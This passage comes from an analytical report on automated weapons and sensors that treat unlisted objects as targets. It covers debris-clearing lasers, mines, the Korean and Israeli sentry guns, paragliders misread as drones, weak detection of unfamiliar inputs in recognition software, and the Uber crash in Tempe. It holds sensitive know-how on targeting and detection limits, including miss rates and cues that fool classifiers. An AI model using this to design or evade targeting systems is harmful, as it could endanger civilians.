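Fox and colleagues call this a conundrum, because the laser has to push the debris in order to measure how strongly it responds. Their method updates an estimate of the fragment's position, speed and *C* with each new measurement during firing. In simulations, they compare the directions from which a laser could approach a fragment, since an angle that lowers the orbit well may be poor for measuring the result. The simulations are much simplified, treating debris as spherical and *C* as constant, and leaving out disturbances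 such as air drag.

### What size, orbit and brightness can rule out

Size is the most useful check, because very few working satellites are smaller than 10 cm. CubeSats, a common type of small satellite, are made of one or more 10 cm cubes. A laser that fired only at objects under 5 cm would spare nearly every satellite and any astronaut, but it could not clear larger fragments.

A rough calculation suggests how much this matters. Suppose that 1% of working satellites, or 158, are unlisted or misplaced at any time (the 1% is invented). They would be about one in 9,600 of the unlisted objects larger than 1 cm, but about one in 130 of those larger than 10 cm. Removing one fragment also does only a little good. Phipps and colleagues estimated that the 190,000 small objects then in low orbit would hit a large one about every three years, and that a small object 1,000 km up stays there for around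 a century. On those figures, removing one prevents a collision about once in 5,700 times. (Their own formula gives a collision every 1.6 years, which would make it about once in 3,000.)

If a collision is about as bad as losing a working satellite, firing at every unlisted object over 1 cm would do slightly more good than harm, but firing at those over 10 cm would do far more harm than good. The figures are old and the comparison leaves out a lot, including the new debris that a collision creates. Even so, firing at large unlisted objects seems hard to justify without some further check.

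The laser system would have difficulty measuring an object's size. The wide-angle telescope in the 2015 design can resolve only about 0.08 degrees, or 140 metres at a distance of 100 km, so a bolt and a satellite would both appear as points of light. The system would have to estimate size from brightness, which depends on how much light the object reflects as well as its area. A dark satellite 20 cm across that reflects 2.5% of the sunlight looks as bright as a 10 cm fragment that reflects 10%. Distance also affects the estimate, because an object twice as far away appears a quarter as bright.

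The tracking telescope could do much better. Timing the laser pulses gives the distance, and the telescope's planned resolution is about 3 cm at 100 km. At that distance, a satellite one metre across would be about 30 times wider than the smallest detail the telescope can make out, which should be plenty to tell it from a bolt. A very small satellite would still be hard to tell from a fragment of the same size.

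An object's orbit is less useful for identifying it. After a Russian satellite and the American satellite Iridium 33 collided in 2009, the tilt of the fragments' orbits stayed within a small fraction of a degree of the original, according to tracking data that Walker and Vasile analysed. But Iridium 33 belonged to a constellation, and its working sister satellites had almost the same tilt. A laser system that treated this tilt as a sign of debris would flag them too. Walker and Vasile's design has a similar weakness, since its camera best detects objects that move slowly relative to the laser satellite. These objects are in similar orbits and could include other satellites of the same constellation.

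Signs of activity would be better evidence than a missing catalogue entry. An object that sends radio signals or changes course by itself is not debris. A lack of activity doesn't show that an object is debris, because a working satellite can be silent and coast for weeks, much as a friendly aircraft can fail to answer an IFF query.

### An astronaut outside a station

No laser fired from the ground or from orbit is known to have injured an astronaut. The lasers that now track satellites and debris are far weaker than those proposed for clearing debris. The laser at ESA's station on Tenerife has a power of under 100 watts, according to an ESA article republished by SciTechDaily. That is too little to nudge debris, although it can damage sensitive instruments on satellites. The ground laser that Phipps and colleagues designed would average about 91,000 watts.

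An astronaut on a spacewalk is missing from the catalogue, just as a passer-by is missing from a sentry gun's registry. To a laser on another satellite, the astronaut would be an object moving at several kilometres a second, like a piece of debris. But there are few crewed stations, and trackers know their positions well. The simplest protection is a rule that the laser never fires into a zone around a station, however its software classifies an object there. The rule would also cover visiting spacecraft and any tool an astronaut lets go of.

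A laser mounted on the station itself would be unlikely to target an astronaut working outside, because the 2015 software looks for objects that streak across the view and an astronaut hardly moves relative to the station. The greater risk is that the astronaut, or a robotic arm, gets between the laser and its target. Switching the laser off during spacewalks would remove that risk.

Leaving the debris in orbit endangers astronauts too. In 2011 Phipps and colleagues put the chance of a fatal debris strike on the International Space Station at about 7% per decade. They also noted that its crew had twice taken shelter in a docked capsule because an approaching object's track was too uncertain.

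### A list of permitted targets

The US military already restricts what its lasers may light up in orbit. An instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2008) allowed operators to track and photograph objects on an "approved safe list" without asking permission each time. The Department of Defense's *Management of Laser Illumination of Objects in Space* (2016) later replaced a broader set of rules from 2000. The US Space Force's *LCH Reports Handbook* (2022) includes a counterpart to the safe list, the Lasing Approval List, among the files of the Laser Clearinghouse, the office that helps keep military lasers from accidentally hitting satellites.

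The US rules of December 2025 also rely on a Lasing Approval List of permitted targets. They set three categories of risk and require case-by-case approval before anyone aims a laser at an object not on the list. Laser weapons in operational use are exempt.

A list of permitted targets reverses the registry rule, under which an object is safe only if it has an entry. With a target list, an unlisted object is safe unless someone approves the shot. This protects secret satellites and astronauts, because nobody has listed them. If the operators lose the list, they have no permitted targets, and the laser stays off. The main remaining danger is that the operators aim at what they believe is a listed object and hit something else.

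This protection also covers debris. Phipps and colleagues counted only about 2,200 large derelicts in low orbit, so operators could get approval for them one at a time. They could hardly do so for 100,000 small fragments a year, each first seen seconds before the shot. The approving authority could instead permit a whole class, such as anything under 5 cm in a certain band of altitudes, but the safety of satellites would then depend on the laser's measurement of size and no longer on a list alone.

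The exemption for weapons exists because a crew under attack cannot wait for approval. It matters for satellites because a laser beam fired upwards continues past its target. The anti-drone lasers used near El Paso would presumably be exempt when fired at a suspected smuggler's drone. By contrast, DEPS's *Laser Deconfliction* (2025), which describes a course run with the Clearinghouse, calls avoiding satellites a critical part of testing military lasers.

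### Steering around what nobody has listed

The approval list covers only the object the operators aim at. To protect everything else, they calculate when satellites will pass near the beam and don't fire at those moments, a method called *predictive avoidance*. AGI's *LaserCAT Uses* describes software that does this for lasers on the ground. The user sets the angle of a safety cone around the beam, and the program searches a satellite database for objects that will enter the cone.

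A cone that extends 0.1 degrees to each side of the beam gives a protected zone about 3.5 km across at 1,000 km. A satellite moving at 7.5 km/s crosses it in half a second, so the laser loses very little firing time. If the satellite could be up to 20 km ahead of or behind its predicted position, the laser has to stay off for about six seconds. The Clearinghouse's files include data on this uncertainty, so operators can allow for a satellite that is somewhat off its predicted position.

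Operators can't plan laser firings around an object that is missing from the database, because the program has no orbit from which to predict when it will pass. The program reports the sky as clear whether it is empty or contains only unlisted objects. Checking a wider cone of sky doesn't help, because it only catches more objects that are already in the database.

A pulsed laser is very unlikely to hit an unlisted object that happens to cross its beam. An object one metre across passes through a 31 cm beam in about 0.17 milliseconds, while the pulses in Phipps and colleagues' design come about 80 milliseconds apart. An object that flew straight through the beam's path near the target would therefore escape about 998 times in 1,000, whereas a continuous beam would hit it every time. The gaps between pulses would not protect an unlisted satellite that the laser had mistaken for debris, because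 the laser would follow it across the sky and aim every pulse at it.

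## What happens when the unlisted object is a person?

A person on foot has no transponder, files no flight plan and appears in no catalogue. Aircraft and satellites usually disappear from a registry because something has gone wrong, such as a power failure or a poorly tracked manoeuvre, but people were never listed. A weapon that fires at anyone unlisted therefore treats nearly everyone within range as a target, including farmers, children, medics and the enemy's wounded.

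Movement and heat are much weaker evidence about people than about missiles, because a soldier and a farmer walk at the same pace and give off the same heat.

### Mines

An anti-personnel mine is the extreme case because it has no registry at all. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 2025) defines such mines as munitions that explode from "the presence, proximity, or contact of a person". In a common design, enough weight on a pressure plate sets off the charge, so the mine cannot distinguish a child from a soldier. Phalanx has no registry either, but it has limits on target speed and a crew who can switch it off, whereas a mine can keep working for decades after the war ends.

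Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), which summarises the latest Landmine Monitor. Some 84% were civilians, and half of them were children. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports at least 1,955 deaths and 4,930 injuries. The total was 10% higher than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the mine-clearance charity MAG.

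Of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 and improvised mines caused 2,077, together 58%. Most of the rest came from unidentified types of mine and from unexploded or abandoned weapons such as shells and grenades. Unexploded and abandoned weapons caused more than half of the casualties among children, who often pick them up.

In the 2024 figures, such devices hit roughly nine civilians for every fighter. The figures list 5,385 civilian casualties and 593 military ones, a category that includes militias, plus 31 deminers and 270 people of unknown status. By the threshold formula used earlier for aircraft, accepting this ratio makes sense only if stopping one fighter prevents at least nine times the loss caused by hitting one civilian.

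This comparison leaves out the main military purpose of mines, which is to slow or deter enemies who never step on them. On the other hand, it counts every injured fighter as an enemy, although some probably belonged to the side that laid the mine.

### Sentry guns in Korea and around Gaza

A sentry gun is a turret that detects and tracks people by itself. SIPRI found only three models in 2017: South Korea's SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and Israel's Sentry Tech, which guarded the border with the Gaza Strip. All three combine ordinary and infrared cameras and recognise people mainly by heat and movement. The Super aEgis II can supposedly detect a person 3 km away by day and 2.2 km away at night.

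*A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) reports that the SGR-A1's software distinguishes humans from animals and other objects. This keeps the gun from firing at deer, but none of the three guns can distinguish a civilian from a soldier.

The designers reportedly added other cues, so that the SGR-A1 can detect arms held high in surrender and the Super aEgis II can detect explosives under a person's outer clothing. DMZ War's *DMZ Tech & Robots*, a weaker source, describes a spoken access code for the SGR-A1. If an intruder ten metres away cannot give the code, the gun can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its machine gun. Such a code would work like IFF for people and have the same weakness, because someone who is deaf, badly hurt or a stranger to the area gives no valid answer. Similarly, a wounded soldier may be unable to raise both arms to surrender.

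According to SIPRI, the SGR-A1 and Sentry Tech can only alert an operator, who then takes control, speaks to the person through the gun's audio equipment and decides whether to fire. The company that makes the Super aEgis II originally designed it to operate entirely by itself. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. The company said all its customers used this mode, but it also kept a fully autonomous one.

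Other accounts disagree about whether the SGR-A1 needed a person's approval to fire. Velez-Green (2015), in *The Foreign Policy Essay*, cites several reports that it could choose and fire at targets by itself while an operator supervised. In 2007, the leader of Samsung's design team said that a human, "not the robot", should make the final decision to shoot, which Velez-Green takes to imply that the robot could make it. But the remark is equally consistent with a gun that cannot fire by itself, and Samsung insisted that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button.

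A photo caption in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) describes the gun as firing "if a human grants the command". The report argues against fully autonomous weapons, so the organisation had little reason to understate what the gun could do. It therefore seems more likely that a person had to approve each shot, at least in normal use.

Accounts also conflict about where the Korean guns were. *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2014), which relays a news agency report, places one at a guard post inside the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the buffer strip between North and South Korea. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) puts the guard post on the zone's southern side. StrategyPage (2011) reported that South Korea was installing Super aEgis II turrets along the zone. But SIPRI states that the 1953 armistice bans such weapons there and that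 South Korea has never deployed either gun in the zone, though its army tried the SGR-A1 in Iraq and Afghanistan. The accounts may differ partly over where the zone ends, since a gun just south of the boundary can still cover the ground inside it. South Korea had retired the SGR-A1 by 2017.

The registry rule can still apply when a person must approve the shot. In the 2010 trial, operators could order the robot to fire at an intruder if they could not identify the person through its audio or video link.

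Operators usually have more time to identify a person than a missile. By Velez-Green's figures, the SGR-A1 could spot someone two miles away in daylight and hit targets up to 800 metres away. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s would take about 29 minutes to come within range, and someone running at 5 m/s about 8 minutes. Woods or hills would shorten these times. Velez-Green's argument for automatic fire is that snipers may escape while an operator decides, and that attacks at many points at once could overwhelm the operators.

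### Tags for friendly soldiers

An army could create a registry for a sentry gun by issuing radio tags to its soldiers. The gun would query each person it detected and hold fire if it received a valid reply. This would protect the soldiers, but the gun would fire at a farmer or a child who had no tag.

Suppose that 50 soldiers, 30 villagers and one infiltrator pass a gun in a day, and that 2% of tags fail (these figures are invented). Under the registry rule, the gun's targets would be one soldier, all 30 villagers and the infiltrator. Perfect tags would protect only the soldier, and the infiltrator would still be only 3% of the targets. An army that counted only accidents among its own troops would conclude that perfect tags had solved the problem.

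The army could also issue tags to the villagers, but children could lose theirs, visitors could arrive without warning, and an infiltrator could steal one. Once most villagers carried tags, operators would also have more reason to suspect anyone without one.

The maker of the Super aEgis II was reportedly working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform. A villager in a work jacket would be a target if the software listed friendly uniforms and the gun fired at everyone else, but not if the gun fired only at people in listed enemy uniforms.

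Neither version would protect a wounded enemy soldier, because the software would correctly identify the soldier as an enemy. The law protects fighters who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight, so the gun would also need to detect surrender and serious injury.

### People in the air

A pilot who ejects leaves the aircraft's transponder behind. The pilot may carry a rescue beacon, but it does not respond to IFF queries. On radar, the pilot appears as a new, slow object without the aircraft's friendly label.

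A pilot under a parachute typically falls at about 6 m/s and drifts with the wind. A descent from 3,000 metres would take a little over eight minutes, and a 10 m/s wind would carry the pilot 5 km in that time, possibly over a defended site. Missile defences are unlikely to fire at something so slow. Counter-drone systems are more dangerous because they have to detect small, slow objects.

Paragliders are even easier to confuse with drones. They fly at roughly 10 m/s, can circle over one place and usually carry no transponder. The US Remote ID rule applies only to drones, so a paraglider that doesn't broadcast isn't breaking it. The table compares typical cues.

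| Cue | Person under a parachute | Powered paraglider | Small drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movement | Drifts with the wind and sinks | About 10 m/s, can turn and climb | 0–20 m/s, can turn, climb and hover |
| Spinning blades | None | One propeller | Usually several |
| Heat | A human body | A human body and an engine | Small motors and a battery |
| Remote ID broadcast | None | None | Usually required in the US |

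The propeller is a particularly misleading cue, because counter-drone radars can use the Doppler shift from spinning blades to tell drones from birds. That test would classify a powered paraglider as a drone. A human body returns a much stronger echo than a small plastic drone, but a large cargo drone can return one just as strong. A camera is better because it can show a person hanging beneath a wing, but this only helps if someone checks the image before the system fires.

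Under US doctrine, misclassifying a paraglider as a drone can move the decision to fire from a higher commander to the lowest-level units. The crew may then assume that nobody is aboard and set the threshold for firing, measured as the probability that the object is an attacker, close to zero. If one person is aboard and shooting down a real attacker would save five lives, the threshold is 1/(1 + 5), or 17%.

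Recognising that a paraglider is carrying a person does not prove that it is harmless. Hamas fighters used paragliders to cross from Gaza into Israel on 7 October 2023, so a crew on that border would have more reason for suspicion than one guarding an airport near a popular paragliding site.

### Can a closed zone make the rule acceptable?

Some defenders of automatic border guns accept that the sensors cannot tell a farmer from a soldier, so they propose keeping farmers out. If an army fences and marks a strip of land so well that nobody harmless enters, anyone inside is probably hostile. US commanders use similar reasoning when they restrict the airspace over submarine bases.

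Velez-Green argues that the DMZ meets this condition because it is so heavily fortified that no civilians are in it. According to the essay, this is why Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human there as an enemy. Velez-Green adds that a gun able to fire without waiting for approval would deter attacks and so make war less likely, but acknowledges that such a gun would "surely do more harm than good" on the US–Mexican border, where most people who cross illegally are no military threat.

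SIPRI reports a similar disagreement about the law. Some argue that a fully autonomous sentry gun is always unlawful because it cannot recognise civilians. Others would allow one where it is reasonable to assume that no civilians are present and the use of force would be proportionate.

Keeping people out of the zone reduces the number of harmless people the gun could hit, but the chance that a particular intruder is hostile depends on who still gets in. If five infiltrators and five refugees cross a nearly empty zone in a year, half of the people the gun treats as enemies are refugees.

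Refugees sometimes try to cross the DMZ. Velez-Green writes that most North Korean refugees go around it through China, so some may not. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reports that South Korea halted an earlier plan to replace human guards with sensors and armed robots because the sensors failed to detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross. A refugee arrives on foot from the enemy's side without warning, just as an infiltrator does, and a deserter may be in enemy uniform. Velez-Green proposes that an operator switch the gun off after a mistake, but concedes that this might not save the first people it hits.

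Minefields provide much more evidence about why people enter dangerous land. Many residents do not know where the mines are. Others enter knowingly because they have no other land to farm or no safer route to school, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The groups most at risk in 2024 included herders, scrap-metal collectors and women gathering firewood. MAG's *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025) attributes much of this exposure to economic pressure. Some casualties in five countries, including Cambodia and Iraq, had received safety education beforehand, so warnings do not always prevent accidents.

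This evidence applies only partly to a guarded border, because many mined areas have no fence or patrols. A strong fence would keep out most herders, but it would be less effective against people with a pressing reason to cross, such as refugees.

People can also move back into an empty zone. In Syria, casualties from mines and other explosives rose by more than 50% to 1,602 in 2025, after the Assad government fell and large numbers of civilians returned home. An army can switch off its sentry guns when people start to return, but only if it notices them. Croatia instead uses a GPS phone app to warn people approaching a hazardous area. The app cannot help people without phones or warn of mines outside the mapped areas.

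A person's presence in a military zone can be very poor evidence of hostility, because people sometimes have to go there for food. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, a report on the killing of Palestinians seeking food, does not concern automatic guns, but it found that all four sites of one food distribution system were inside militarised areas. Anyone who needed food from those sites had to enter one of these areas. Three of the sites were in Rafah and one was in the Netzarim Corridor, which cuts Gaza in half.

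An army could test its assumption that everyone who enters a closed zone is hostile by running the guns unarmed, as cameras, for a year and finding out who came in. If only 30 people entered and all were hostile, the true share of harmless intruders could still plausibly be as high as 10%, because at that rate a sample of 30 would include no harmless people about 4% of the time. The army would also have to repeat the trial whenever a famine, a ceasefire or a new road gave people another reason to cross.

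## Can recognition software tell an unknown object from a dangerous one?

Recognition software can sometimes tell that an object is unlike anything in its training data, but that doesn't show whether the object is dangerous. Even recognising that an object is unfamiliar is hard. In one 2026 test on simulated radar signals, software spotted unfamiliar drones about as well as a coin toss would. If a defence fires at everything its software doesn't recognise, better detection of unfamiliar objects can also make it hit more harmless ones.

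### Why a paraglider becomes a drone

Some defence systems use hand-written rules to classify objects by speed and course. Recognition software learns from labelled examples instead. Suppose engineers train a neural network on thermal images of drones, birds and aircraft. For each new image, the network computes a score for each class. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

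Now suppose a powered paraglider flies past. It is slow and has a small hot engine, so the network might give it a score of 5 for drone, 2 for aircraft and 1 for bird. The probability of "drone" is then e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e¹), or about 94%. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, so there is no probability left for "none of these". The 94% means only that the image looks much more like a drone than like a bird or an aircraft.

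Real networks can mistake an unknown object for one they have learned. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, give the example of a network that had learned 1,000 classes, none of them rocks, and labelled a picture of rocks as a baseball. They found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get a low probability for every class.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain that training teaches a network the features that separate its own classes and doesn't require it to learn any others. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its internal features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, because its training had never required it to tell them apart. A detector using these features to spot the dogs had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.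 AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one. Similarly, training a network on drones, birds and aircraft does little to make it detect a pair of legs under a wing.

### Letting the software answer "unknown"

The simplest remedy is a *reject option*, which lets the software leave an object unlabelled. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) cites a classic paper by Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Chow's rule sets a penalty of 1 for a wrong label and *t* for no label. A label with probability *p* of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the software should leave the object unlabelled when 1 − *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.1, it does so whenever its most likely label has less than a 90% chance of being right.

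Rejecting predictions below a probability threshold works only if the probabilities are right. The paraglider is accepted as a drone because the network gives that label a probability of 94%. A distant bird that gets 55% for bird and 43% for drone is rejected, although it belongs to a class the network knows. Bendale and Boult object that a threshold rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes.

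*Open-set recognition* is meant to fix this by adding "none of the classes in the training data" as a possible answer. *Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2019) credits Scheirer and colleagues with formally defining open-set recognition. They also introduced *open space risk*, the risk of giving a known label to something far from every training example.

Bendale and Boult adapted the idea to deep networks with a method called OpenMax. For each class, it averages the network's raw scores over the training images that the network classified correctly. It then measures how far each of those images' scores is from the average and fits a statistical curve to the largest distances. OpenMax uses the curve to estimate the probability that a new image is too far from the average to belong to the class, and moves a corresponding share of the image's score for that class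 to an extra class, "unknown". The paraglider may score highly for "drone" even though its overall pattern of scores is unlike that of any drone in the training data.

*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (Liu, Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler cut-off for drones' radio signals. The software rejects a signal if its distance from the nearest class is more than three standard deviations above that class's average distance. If signals from one type of drone lie at an average distance of 4, with a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off is 7. Liu, Meer and colleagues trained the software on real recordings of 18 types of drone, tested it on six more, and report that it rejected the unseen types. When it then sorted the rejected signals into groups, it split one type between two groups, probably because that drone sends different signals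 when hovering, recording and navigating. The method also can't assess an object that sends no radio signal, such as a paraglider.

A third approach, *out-of-distribution detection*, tests only whether an input is unlike the training data. The usual measure, defined in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs through. A lower share is better. Researchers call it a false positive rate, but "positive" here means "familiar", so it doesn't measure how often harmless objects are treated as threats.

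The rate at which software mistakes unfamiliar images for familiar ones depends heavily on which unfamiliar images researchers choose. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN, a method that cut this rate from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pair of image collections. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) reports a best result of 76.93% for ODIN on a harder collection. The networks and familiar classes also differed, so the choice of unfamiliar images may not explain the whole gap. Operators of a defence system can't choose which unfamiliar objects it will encounter, so a good score on one collection is weak evidence of how the system would perform in use.

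### What recent tests found

Small drones reflect about as much radar energy as birds, according to *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026), so the Doppler test for spinning blades helps tell the two apart. In *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026) simulated a radar that applies this test to reflected 5G phone signals. They used five types of drone and birds as their six classes, and left one to three of the drone types out of the training data.

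The software correctly identified up to 97% of the familiar objects. But its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar drones ranged from 0.245 to 0.630 across the training methods compared, where 0.5 is chance level. The lowest score came when only a racing drone was left out of training, and it means the software usually rated that drone as more familiar than the familiar objects. High accuracy on known classes therefore did not show that the software could detect unknown ones.

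The authors give more emphasis to a different result. With their preferred training method, the software could sort two types of drone it had not been trained on into separate groups almost perfectly. This could help analysts study new drones later, but a defence system would first have to detect that the drones were new.

Software often misses even familiar drones in thermal video. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained seven versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, on a collection of 220 thermal videos. On the test videos, they missed between 42% and 54% of the drones. The version that missed the fewest also raised the most false alarms: 37% of its detections were wrong. The researchers examined another version's mistakes and found that it consistently labelled aircraft as drones.

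Software can fail to recognise a familiar object when it is filmed with a different camera. A detector trained on those videos missed 99.9% of the drones in a second collection, which was filmed from another drone and stored in false colour. Almost all the detections it did make there were wrong. If an army replaced its cameras without retraining the software, the system could therefore treat drones it used to recognise as unknown objects.

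Results can be much better in a narrow setting such as a room, which contains far fewer kinds of object than a border or the sky over a city. *HOOD* (Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach, 2023) used a short-range radar indoors to detect people and flag other moving or stationary objects as unfamiliar, with an average AUROC of about 0.94.

Larger models recognise many more classes, but they have gaps too. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a phrase, on 560 phrases. No model recognised more than 60% of the harder images. The average was 51.4% for models released in 2024 and 52.4% for those from 2025. The test may understate the models' ability. The researchers chose the harder images because one vision-language model scored them as poor matches for their phrases, and some may be bad examples of those phrases.

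Published research may also contain little information about current military targets. According to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), more than half of the studies on recognising targets in one common kind of radar image still use a dataset from the 1990s.

### Distance, weather and disguise

Lenhard and colleagues broke down the misses of one detector, which missed 54% of drones overall.

| Condition | Drones missed |
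| --- | --- |
| Smaller than 8 × 8 pixels | 71% |
| Between 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 pixels | 45% |
| Between 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels | 34% |
| In front of water | 12% |
| In front of sky | 22% |
| In front of an urban area | 68% |
| Temperature distinct from the surroundings | 38% |
| Temperature close to the surroundings | 65% |

The first row matters most at long range. Suppose a thermal camera 640 pixels wide covers a 10-degree view. A drone 35 cm across would not appear 8 pixels wide until it was about 160 metres away, and at 15 m/s it would arrive 11 seconds later. A paraglider's wing, about 10 metres across, would appear 8 pixels wide at 4.6 km. The software would therefore have far more time to classify the paraglider, but this helps only if it has a class for paragliders.

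Weather changes the background as well as the object. Sun, cloud and rain can bring a drone's temperature closer to that of the buildings behind it. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) proposes learning what the background looks like when no target is present, then flagging whatever doesn't fit. The method is meant for places such as the sea, where the background is too irregular for older detectors. But a severe storm could produce many unfamiliar echoes from waves if the training data contained no such storms.

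Deliberate disguise is harder to deal with, because an attacker can try to look familiar. Bendale and Boult describe a picture of a hammerhead shark altered slightly so that a network would mistake it for a scuba diver. OpenMax rejected the picture because the overall pattern of scores was wrong for a diver. They expect it to miss a hammerhead altered to pass as a great white shark, since the two sharks produce such similar patterns.

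An attacker may not need a disguise, because software trained on a popular camera drone will correctly recognise that model even if somebody has attached explosives to it. The owner of an odd-looking research balloon has no reason to make it resemble anything in a weapon's training data, so the software may not recognise it.

### Why "unknown" doesn't mean hostile

Whether an object is unknown depends on the training data as much as on the object. A paraglider is unknown to the three-class network, but a vision-language model trained on millions of captioned photographs would probably recognise it. The pilot's intentions are the same whichever model is used, so labelling the paraglider unknown doesn't show whether it is dangerous.

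*Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) formally defines the goal of open-set recognition as naming every known class correctly and putting everything else into a single class called unknown. The definition doesn't include intentions, so a new attack drone and a new crop-spraying drone both belong in the unknown class.

Designers have to decide how a system should respond to a signal it doesn't recognise, and they have made opposite choices. The 2026 radar method treats an echo that doesn't fit the background as a "putative target". The indoor radar in *HOOD* reports "no presence" when it detects only unfamiliar clutter. Both choices make sense for their purpose, but the fact that a signal is unfamiliar isn't enough to justify either one.

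A better detector of unknown objects can do harm under the registry rule. Suppose a defence system's registry consists of two classes, birds and aircraft, and the system fires at anything its software doesn't label as one of them. In this invented example, 100 unusual but harmless objects, 5 unusual attackers and 1,000 ordinary birds and aircraft come within range in a year. An ordinary classifier has to label each unusual object as a bird, an aircraft or a drone. If it labels 40% of them as drones, the system fires at 40 harmless objects and 2 attackers.

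Engineers now add a detector that flags 80% of unusual objects as unknown. The system fires at the 80 harmless objects the detector flags and at 8 of the remaining 20, or 88 in total. At the standard 95% setting, the detector also flags 5% of the ordinary birds and aircraft, which adds 50 more. The system now hits 4.4 of the 5 attackers on average instead of 2, but it fires at 138 harmless objects instead of 40.

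The software has improved, since it no longer labels most paragliders as drones. If the system fired only at objects labelled as drones, this improvement would cut the number of harmless targets from 40 to 8, but would also let more attackers through.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019) as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did.

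| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
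| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. Each time the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions and treated Herzberg as a new object. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. When it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to predict any movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually do, but she was walking across it. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have covered about 4 metres, roughly the width of a lane, between the first detection and the first "bicycle" label, so her earlier positions would have shown where she was going.

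A steady "pedestrian" label might not have been enough either. The software assumed a pedestrian meant to cross only if they were near a crosswalk, although it could sometimes predict a crossing elsewhere from the pedestrian's speed. Uber's test drivers had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such crossings.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

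By a rough calculation, the car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. At the braking rate police measured on that road, it needed about 21 metres to stop. Full braking at that moment might just have prevented the crash, and would at least have made the impact much slower. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations Volvo simulated.

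The NTSB found that the crash probably happened because the person in the driver's seat was streaming a television show and not watching the road. It said that Uber's poor safety procedures, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs also contributed. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to expect pedestrians anywhere on the road. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

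The mistake with the movement history could easily happen in a weapon. Suppose a paraglider has circled over the same hill for ten minutes when the software changes its label from "bird" to "drone". If the system drops the history, its only record is of a drone that has just appeared near the base. Keeping the history doesn't require better recognition. A system could also treat frequent relabelling as a warning. Herzberg's label changed at least seven times in under five seconds, which was good evidence that none of the labels could be trusted.

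Uber's assumption about crosswalks also has the same weakness as the assumption that nobody harmless enters a closed military zone.

A weapon under the registry rule would treat unknown objects in the opposite way to the car. The car wrongly assumed that an "other" object would stay where it was and drove on, whereas the weapon would have fired at the first "other" label. A car also needs correct labels less than a weapon does, because it should avoid hitting almost anything solid in its path, while a weapon has to distinguish between objects that may look and move alike.

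Correct recognition would probably have saved Herzberg, because Uber wanted its cars to brake for pedestrians. A weapon that correctly recognised a paraglider would still fire at it unless its designers had put paragliders on the list of things to spare, and they might have left them off for a weapon on the border with Gaza.

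## Does a human check prevent the mistake?

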